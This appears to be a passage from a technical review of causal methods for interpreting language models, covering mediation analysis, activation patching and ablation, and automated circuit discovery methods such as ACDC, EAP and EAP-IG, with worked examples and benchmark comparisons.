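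Zhu and colleagues use patching to find the important layers, then almost silence each head in turn. They keep the heads whose removal weakens the misleading sentence's influence without much loss of accuracy on clean prompts. In one test, the model Hulu-Med 4B followed the misleading sentence 45% of the time. Removing six selected heads cut this to 14%, while removing six random heads cut it only to 41%. The model still correctly answered 96% of the clean questions it had answered correctly before. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't show how much the causal selection helped. The study compared the selected heads with random heads and with other kinds of method, but not with heads chosen by correlation and removed in the same way.

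Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, try to adjust for the confounder instead. They look for heads responsible for toxic text, using the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):

PNS = P(Y would be toxic if Z = 1, and would not be toxic if Z = 0),

where Z is a property of the head's activation. This is a counterfactual quantity, on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to observe directly, so they estimate a lower bound from recordings. In a network, however, researchers can measure it with reruns, so the main reason to estimate the bound is to save compute.

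To represent shared influences such as topic and style, they train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs it. It reduces the activations of all the heads to 32 numbers, which serve as the confounder. They then fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from one head and these numbers. If bᵢ is the head's contribution to the prediction for example i and gᵢ is the confounder's, both measured from their averages, the head's score is proportional to

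Σᵢ (bᵢ² + 2bᵢgᵢ).

This needs strong assumptions. The 32 numbers must contain every common cause, but if they captured the full upstream state, the head would have no variation left, which is the same problem as before. They also summarise heads in later layers, and back-door adjustment must not include variables downstream of the head under test. The second term of the score is also a concern, because when two heads' contributions vary equally, the head whose contribution rises and falls with the confounder's gets the higher score. The labels also appear to describe the model's input sentences, not the text it generates. If so, a head can't affect them, and the score measures how well the head detects toxicity.

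Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully identified the causes of toxic output, and they list the VAE assumption as a limitation. CausalDetox still does well in practice. Steering the heads it chose away from toxic text gave lower average toxicity than steering heads chosen by probe accuracy, in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, a toxicity classifier gave an average score of 0.250 without steering, 0.208 with the probe-selected heads and 0.183 with the CausalDetox heads. Human raters agreed on the order, but the gap between the two selections was equivalent to about one output in 60. The two methods use entirely different scoring rules, so the comparison can't show whether the correction for confounding helped.

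### Whether claims should name their causal quantity

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state exactly which quantity they are trying to measure (the estimand), which interventions it refers to, and which alternative explanations the evidence leaves open. For example, a probe may predict refusal from one layer's activations because an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. This confounder matters only if the researchers claim that the layer affects refusal rather than just predicts it.

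In their pilot study, the claims that readers could take as stronger than the evidence followed a few patterns. Authors described probe results with causal verbs, called a patching result "the circuit" although other circuits might exist, and generalised from a single set of prompts. The main annotator's confidence ratings averaged 4.9 for claims with no gap and 4.0 for claims two causal levels above their evidence. But agreement between annotators on confidence was close to chance, so these ratings are weak evidence of how clear-cut the judgments were.

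In 2025, before the paper appeared, Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge methods by the results. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if the method has found something that also holds outside that task. They cite probes on SAE features that failed when the data changed.

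The right standard of evidence depends on the use. A monitor that flags likely refusals needs only a reliable association, as long as new prompts resemble those in its training data. A detoxification tool needs to lower toxicity on new prompts, and CausalDetox could be useful even if its causal reasoning is wrong. But the measure of success can improve for the wrong reason. For example, a team that judged Alam's ablations by the unfairness rate alone would have picked the Llama heads whose removal left nearly a third of the answers impossible to classify.

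## Mediation: measuring how much of an effect passes through a component

Suppose that changing one word of a prompt changes a model's answer, and that patching a certain attention head changes the answer too. The head might carry nearly all of the word's effect or very little of it, and mediation analysis measures how much. The unknown graph is still the circuit, but each node now has a value for how much of the effect of one particular prompt change reaches the output through it.

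### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be the input, M the mediator and Y the output. M(x) is the value M takes by itself when the input is x, and Y(x, m) is the output when the input is x and someone sets the mediator to m. If the input changes from 0 to 1, then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

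The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the new input. With many patients or prompts, one averages each effect across them.

For example, let M = 2x and y = 3x + 4M + xM. There are four combinations to compute:

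| Input x | Mediator M | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, its value when x = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, its value when x = 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 2, its value when x = 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2, its value when x = 1 | 13 |

The total effect is 13, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 8. The remaining 2 comes from the interaction term xM, which is zero unless both the input and the mediator change. Because of this interaction, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

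We can also measure the indirect effect with the input held at 1, which gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 13 − 3 = 10. This version includes the interaction, and 3 + 10 does equal 13. Both versions are called the "natural indirect effect". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) uses the term for the 8, while *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) uses it for the 10.

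Mixing the two conventions leads to mistakes. *CausalPrune* (2026), which presents a method for discarding image tokens that a vision-language model doesn't need, defines both effects as Pearl does and then states that they sum to the total if a statistical independence assumption holds. That assumption isn't enough, because the sum requires the absence of interaction. The example above has no randomness, so any independence assumption holds trivially, but the effects are 3 and 8 and the total is 13.

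To measure the controlled direct effect, the experimenter holds the mediator at a chosen value m. In the example, this effect equals 3 + m, so it is 3 if m = 0 and 5 if m = 2. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed.

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin for headaches caused by her drug. She takes aspirin only when she takes the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the treatment cures her, and the entire effect comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. An indirect effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a mediator doesn't matter.

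### Why these effects are hard to measure in people

Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as she would have taken without the drug. Pearl notes that measuring this outcome would require testing the same patient both with and without the drug.

A randomised trial assigns the drug at random, but patients still decide how much aspirin to take. If sicker patients take more aspirin and also recover less often, illness confounds the effect of the mediator, aspirin, on recovery. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* makes the general point that randomising a treatment does not randomise its mediators.

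Under strong assumptions, researchers can still estimate the average from ordinary data:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_v Σ_m E[Y | x = 1, M = m, v] P(M = m | x = 0, v) P(v),

where v stands for confounders recorded before treatment. This combines the recovery rates of treated patients at each level of aspirin use with the aspirin use of untreated patients. One of the assumptions is known as cross-world independence. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains it as independence between the outcome in a world with one treatment and the mediator in a world with another. No trial can check this, because no patient lives in both worlds.

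The assumption fails when an earlier mediator affects both a later mediator and the outcome. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* studies how much of bystander CPR's benefit comes from restarting the circulation. Rescuers record the heart's rhythm only after compressions have begun, so CPR may have altered it. The rhythm may also affect both the circulation and the patient's recovery. Computing Y(1, M(0)) would then require each patient to have two rhythms at once, the one with CPR for its direct effect on recovery and the one without CPR for its effect on circulation.

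Recording the rhythm doesn't help. Ignoring it leaves circulation and recovery confounded, but adjusting for it in the usual way is also wrong, because the rhythm is partly a result of the treatment. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same problem in a study of leukaemia. Its analysis gives each person a random draw from the mediator values of similar untreated people, instead of the value that person would have had without treatment. The resulting "interventional" effects can be determined from data, but they differ from the natural effects.

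### Why a network avoids the problem

In a network, a researcher can measure Y(1, M(0)) directly with activation patching, by saving M(0) from a run on the first prompt and inserting it into a run on the second. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs fill in the whole table of the worked example.

An earlier mediator that also affects the outcome is no obstacle either, and transformers have many such mediators. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the routes around a component its bypass. In a patched run, an earlier head keeps its new value along the bypass while the component has the value it computed from the head's old one, a combination that cannot occur in a patient.

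The researcher still has to choose which run to intervene on. Inserting M(1) into a run on the first prompt raises the output by 8, from 0 to 8. Inserting M(0) into a run on the second prompt lowers it by 10, from 13 to 3. If the second prompt is clean and the first is a corrupted version of it, researchers call these experiments denoising and noising, respectively. The difference between the two effects, 2, is the interaction.

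### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

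To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the experiment kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron its value from the run with "man". To measure the direct effect, it changed the prompt to "man" but held the neuron at its value from the run with "nurse". Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions produced 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

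For attention heads they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The change to the input was from "she" to "he", and the mediator was the set of weights that determines where a head looks. (Later studies usually patch the head's output instead.)

Vig and colleagues concluded that the bias is sparse. Changing ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all the neurons. Many of the other heads reduce the effect, so the strongest positive heads can match the net total on their own.

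In every GPT-2 model, the separate effects of the heads summed to within about 11% of their joint effect. In GPT-2 Small, however, the separate effects of the neurons summed to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but it could partly result from measuring effects as a ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 131, an effect of about 130. On a logarithmic scale, the same neurons would show no interaction. Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under several other measures, so the ratio may not be the full explanation.

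### When interaction is small

The direct and indirect effects of heads also added up roughly to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is highly nonlinear. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found a reason. They prove that the size of the interaction is at most

(change in the component) × (change in its bypass) × (maximum curvature of the output).

In the worked example, M changes by 2, x changes by 1, and the curvature linking them is 1, so the interaction is their product, 2. Swapping "she" for "he" changes the activations only a little, so the product is small.

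When the two prompts are less similar, which heads appear most important can depend heavily on whether the researcher uses noising or denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads both ways. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, 0.60 on a gender-bias task, and about 0.51 on two tasks whose prompts differed more. In larger GPT-2 models, the correlations on those last two tasks fell as low as 0.15 and 0.10.

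Artificial benchmarks may conceal this. Researchers often test their methods on Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component.

Interaction can be minor in trained models too. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) patched groups of heads in various combinations. Adding up the groups' separate effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and including every interaction between groups raised this only to 57.8%. The remaining 42.2% was not due to interaction between the groups.

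### How language models do arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used mediation analysis to follow a calculation through a network. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They took two questions that differed only in their numbers, with answers r and r′. They saved the output of one MLP or attention block at one token position while the model processed the question with answer r, then inserted it into the run on the other question. If P is the probability before patching and P* the probability after, their indirect effect is

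½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ].

It is large when the patch makes the model favour the answer to the question that the activation came from.

Three groups of components had large effects: the first MLP at the number positions, attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question, where the late MLPs compute the answer.

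To test this, they chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component should still have an effect if it carries the numbers, but not if it carries only the answer. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. It fell similarly in the other models they tested on two-number questions. In the attention blocks, the layers with the largest effects stayed much the same.

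The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because the formula behaves differently when r and r′ are equal. It then reduces to (q − p)²/(2pq), where p and q are the probabilities of the shared answer before and after patching. A 10% rise in the probability of r contributes 0.05 to the score when the answers differ, but the score is only 0.0045 when they are the same. Small effects nearly vanish, so the components with the largest effects account for a larger share. If Stolfo and colleagues used the same formula in both conditions, it could explain part of the drop. The contrast between the MLPs and the attention blocks is better evidence for their account, since the formula was the same for both.

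They also checked whether the late MLPs matter for any question whose answer is a number. Those MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect when the model only had to find a number in the prompt, and 4.2% when it answered factual questions. Within layer 19, they compared the 400 neurons with the largest effects on each task. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in number words shared 50% of these neurons. Arithmetic and number-finding shared 22–23%, while arithmetic and factual questions shared 9–10%, about what chance would produce. The late MLPs thus seem fairly specific to calculation, although the overlap counts ignore the size of each neuron's effect.

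### Choosing the mediator

Vig and colleagues tested neurons and heads, while Stolfo and colleagues mostly tested whole blocks, because testing every neuron in a model with billions of parameters was impractical. By 2024, researchers could choose from many more types of components. Mueller and colleagues compare them in their survey and conclude that the best choice depends on the purpose of the study.

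| Mediator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer, MLP or attention block | There are few to test | Each carries many kinds of information, so a large effect explains little |
| Neuron | It is small, and one can test them all | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | There are far fewer heads than neurons, and they show how information moves between words | A head's output is a vector, and most heads have several roles |
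| Subspace of the activations | It can match a concept spread over many neurons | Finding it usually takes a hypothesis and labelled data |
| SAE feature | It is often readable, and finding it takes no prior hypothesis | The SAE loses part of the activations, and someone has to label the features |

Mueller and colleagues consider layers, heads or neurons sufficient for a researcher who only wants to know where something happens. They recommend subspaces for testing a specific hypothesis about how the model works, and SAE features or similar directions for exploring without a hypothesis. These options are mostly linear, which is a limitation because some concepts have other shapes. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction captures.

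Attention heads remain a popular choice of mediator. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a handful of heads mediated nearly all of the effect on its visual tasks, while almost all the others scored near zero. It concluded that these models have little redundancy. However, if two heads can perform the same function, patching either one alone may change nothing, so redundancy could also produce scores near zero.

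A component can also mediate an effect when a model answers directly but not when it reasons first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied whether vision-language models match images by their objects or by the relations between those objects. Zeroing the three heads of Gemma-4-26B with the largest effects on relational matching reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With those heads still zeroed, the model scored 100% when it reasoned in writing before answering, so the heads are necessary for direct answers but not for answers reached through written reasoning.

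### Zero, mean or patched value

An intervention also needs a replacement value, and different values answer different questions. Suppose a model completes "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". One neuron has an activation of 10 after "The key" and 8 after "The keys". Another always has an activation of 9. Each adds its activation to the model's preference for "is" over "are". On the prompt "The key", replacing either neuron's activation changes that preference as follows:

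| Replacement value | Neuron that is 10 or 8 | Neuron that is always 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its value on "The keys" | −2 | 0 |
| Its mean over both prompts | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | −10 | −9 |

The constant neuron carries no information about the prompt, yet zeroing it does almost as much damage as zeroing the informative one, because zeroing also removes whatever constant amount the rest of the network relies on. Patching shows whether a neuron carries the difference between two prompts, and mean ablation shows whether the neuron's departures from its average matter. Mueller and colleagues consider zeroing the least principled of the three methods, because zero has no special meaning for an activation and may be a value the network never normally produces.

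Patching finds only components that respond to the chosen difference between the two prompts, so it misses those that respond only to what the prompts have in common. Mean ablation and zeroing find more components, but some of them are irrelevant to the question. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it might make "is" less likely after "The dog", but this would not show how the model matches verbs to nouns in general.

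In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) treat zeroing and patching as two separate tests. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings of the letters B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the string contained 150 Bs instead of 50. They then searched for heads that passed both tests. Zeroing the heads should remove this change in preference, and patching their average outputs from one kind of prompt into the other should reproduce it.

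The results depended on the order of the letters. When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the difference, and patching reproduced it almost perfectly. When the Cs came first, zeroing twelve heads removed only 66%. Random sets of the same size from the same layers removed 2–7%. The best way to choose heads also depended on the test. For randomly ordered letters, choosing them by a simpler score that estimates each head's contribution gave slightly better removal under zeroing (0.90 compared with 0.87, where 1 is perfect) but clearly worse recovery under patching (0.72 compared with 0.82). With zeroing alone, the simpler method would have looked better.

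The heads also mattered outside the artificial task. Li and colleagues gave the model sixteen short reports in plain English and asked which of two states had more support. They then zeroed eight heads that they had chosen using only the letter strings. This lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random heads.

### An audit of head ablation

Even zeroing a head, the simplest of these interventions, is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) audited an existing program meant to zero single heads in GPT-2 Small and found that it did something else.

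An attention block computes each head's output separately, then multiplies the outputs by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a slice of the numbers after the mixing. Suppose a block has two heads with outputs 3 and 1, and the matrix produces their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head before the mixing leaves 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the mixing leaves 0 and 2, and the 2 still depends on both heads.

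To see how much this mattered, Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The model saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much the ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The results from the faulty and correct versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

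Accuracy was also a poor measure of damage. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying questions right, and an ablation could cut the probability of the right word from 90% to 50% without changing the model's top choice. On simple additions, which served as a comparison task, the model scored 0%, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Log-probability can still change in both cases.

Huang then picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. They were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. Ablating one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the selected five.

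The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974. When a ranking repeats that closely, its top five heads will almost always beat five drawn at random. The control rules out luck in the choice of examples, but it doesn't show that the heads have anything to do with copying.

The comparison with addition was a better test of that, and the heads didn't clearly pass it. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. The gap between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a rerun with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, a different set of five heads did pass (p = 0.001).

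Huang therefore claims only that the five heads have a repeatable effect on the copying task, not that they do the copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to almost everything the model computes afterwards. Huang also tested the heads only by zeroing them, so some of the effect may come from removing a constant contribution, as with the neuron that is always 9. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help settle this.

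## Recovering a task's subgraph by intervening on edges

Circuit discovery also looks for how heads are connected, which a list of heads with large effects leaves out. The unknown graph is the circuit for one behaviour, and researchers usually find it by starting from the full computation graph and deleting whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

GPT-2 Small, with its 144 heads and 12 MLPs, has 11,611 edges if each connected pair counts once. Circuit researchers usually count more, because each head uses its input to compute a query (what to look for), a key (which positions match), and a value (the information to move). Treating these as separate inputs gives 32,491 edges.

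### Patching one edge

Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it. Patching an edge changes what only one of them receives. Let zᵤ be the output of node u in the current run, and z′ᵤ its output on a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original (clean) prompt but calls for a different answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to node v as

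Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ ],

where iᵤᵥ is 1 for an intact edge and 0 for a patched one. The network recomputes zᵤ during the run, so zᵤ may already reflect patches further upstream.

Suppose A is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, B is twice A, and the output is A + B. The clean output is 9. Patching node A lowers the output to 3. Patching only the edge from A to the output gives 1 + 6 = 7, and patching only the edge from A to B gives 3 + 2 = 5. So 2 points of the 6-point drop come through the direct edge, and the other 4 come through B.

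### ACDC

Before 2023, researchers found circuits by hand, through long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated those experiments with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the nodes and a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Keep every edge at first, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
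2. At the current node, patch one incoming edge with its corrupted value. All the edges deleted so far stay patched too.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full network's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the patch raised the divergence by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

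In the toy network where A and B both copy the bit u and only B affects the output Y, let u be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. ACDC starts at Y. It keeps the edge B → Y because patching it changes the output, and deletes A → Y because patching it changes nothing. It then keeps u → B, but deletes u → A because A no longer reaches the output. This leaves the correct circuit, u → B → Y.

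Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year ended in 01 instead. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. On indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to supply the right name, GPT-2 Small has some "negative" heads that push against the correct answer. ACDC missed them when its metric was the difference in logits, the raw scores a network gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. With KL divergence,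 it found them only at very small thresholds. In one case, the order in which it tested a node's parents also changed the result.

The threshold also applies to each deletion separately, so small increases in divergence can add up. With τ = 0.001, a thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.0009 would all pass, and together they would raise it by 0.9.

Conmy and colleagues caution against treating the hand-found circuits as ground truth, because these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

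### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Let L be the metric, and let e and e′ be the clean and corrupted activations on edge E. If L changed linearly with the activation, then

L(x | do(E = e′)) ≈ L(x) + (e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e.

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. For an edge from u to v, the activation is u's output. Since v's input is a sum, changing one term by some amount has the same effect on v as changing the whole sum by that amount. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient, ∇ᵥL, and the score of an edge is

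(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes per pair of prompts are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. In the example where A falls from 3 to 1, the scores are −2 for the direct edge and −4 for the edge to B. These scores are exact because every step in the example is linear.

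EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its estimates for single edges were poor. On a task about completing a Python function's documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice too large. A method can still pick mostly the right edges from such estimates, because selection depends only on their order. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive, a combination that did better than EAP alone.

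ACDC's loop tests each edge once, so the compute it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. They also write that it grows exponentially, which is too pessimistic.

### What integrated gradients repair

EAP fails where the output is flat around the clean activation. Suppose the output is the smaller of z and 1, and z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but a tiny change in z at z = 2 has no effect, so the gradient and the EAP score are both zero.

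KL divergence causes this problem for every edge. It measures how far the output is from the unpatched network's output, so on an unpatched run it is at its minimum of zero, where all its gradients are zero.

EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If x and x′ are the token encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

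(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

In the flat example with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the rest, an average of 0.4, so the estimated effect is −0.8. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient in practice.

They judged circuits by faithfulness instead of by overlap with hand-found circuits. If b is the full network's performance on the clean prompts, b′ its performance on the corrupted prompts, and m now the circuit's performance with every other edge patched, then

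circuit faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the network on corrupted prompts. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on some tasks much more so, although both methods' circuits shared most of their nodes with reference circuits. High overlap does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, if a behaviour depends on a single chain of 20 edges, a circuit that omits one of them has 95% overlap but a faithfulness of 0.

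### Features as nodes

Even an accurate circuit of heads and MLPs can be hard to read, because each component usually does several things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used SAE features as nodes. They wrote each activation vector as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x),

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error ε becomes a node as well, so the graph still accounts for the whole activation. Marks and colleagues scored the nodes with integrated gradients and the edges with a similar approximation, then discarded those below chosen thresholds. The edges run from features in earlier layers to features in later ones.

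They tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison is tilted in favour of features because the nodes include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

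Making the circuit more readable also made it less faithful. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. In the resulting circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause ends, and a final group promotes the matching verb. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

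They had more practical success with a classifier that predicts people's professions. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person looked through the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to predicting a profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

The case for features over neurons has since weakened. Marks and colleagues counted the coordinates of a component's output vector as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the entries of the larger vector inside each MLP, and its circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. About 200 of these neurons, chosen with an attribution method that needs only one backward pass, gave almost perfect faithfulness on the same agreement tasks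 in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit of this kind is about as compact as one made of SAE features, but it needs no SAE and has no error nodes.

### The MIB benchmark

For years, each new method came with its own tasks and its own definition of faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a shared benchmark with four kinds of task and four language models. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. Two numbers summarise the curve:

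- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

A method whose circuits matched the full network at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If the circuits instead favoured the right answer twice as strongly as the network at every size, the CPR would improve to 2 but the CMD would worsen to 1. This can happen because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer, like the negative heads in GPT-2 Small.

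EAP-IG did best overall in the original comparison. Its CMD was at most 0.22 for every combination of model and task, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Surprisingly, patching every edge exactly did not always beat the approximations. On the IOI task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. One likely reason is that exact patching was too slow to run on many prompts. Another is that even an exact score for one edge may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are patched together.

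*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods, which raised CPR for GPT-2 Small on IOI from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the prompts, and mostly achieved a low CMD.

By September 2026, the top entry was MAttr, introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). MAttr learns a score for every edge by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size k and converts the scores to weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It blends each activation with its value on the other prompt according to the edge's weight, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k keeps changing, one training run ranks the edges for circuits of every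 size.

MAttr averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard, and the runner-up averaged 1.95. If an average faithfulness of 1 means matching the network, a score of 5.6 mostly reflects overshooting. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of CPR. They also point out that circuits containing more than half of the network make up half of the scale, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25 from that half.

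Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared MAttr's released circuits with those of JuntaLearner, a method that scores sets of heads together. JuntaLearner had the better CMD on the public test data. It also beat MAttr on two measures they introduced, "kill" and "net". Kill is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit itself is patched, and net is kill minus the average damage this patching does to other tasks. Net would reveal problems like the one in Huang's audit, where ablating the five "copying" heads also harmed addition. MAttr leads the official ranking, but it is not the best choice for someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the network.

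### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can be used to choose the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then checked on another set how often it gave the same answer as the full network. They compared circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method produced for four tasks. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full network's answers less often.

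Their explanation is that patching everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the replacement values. In 96 of 100 selected cases where the wrong preference persisted, restoring some of the intact network's signals reversed it.

Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, however, because a tiny change in the probabilities can flip a close answer and a large change elsewhere may leave every answer the same. The check on answers also used patched runs, so it doesn't show directly which circuit is closer to the mechanism of the intact network.

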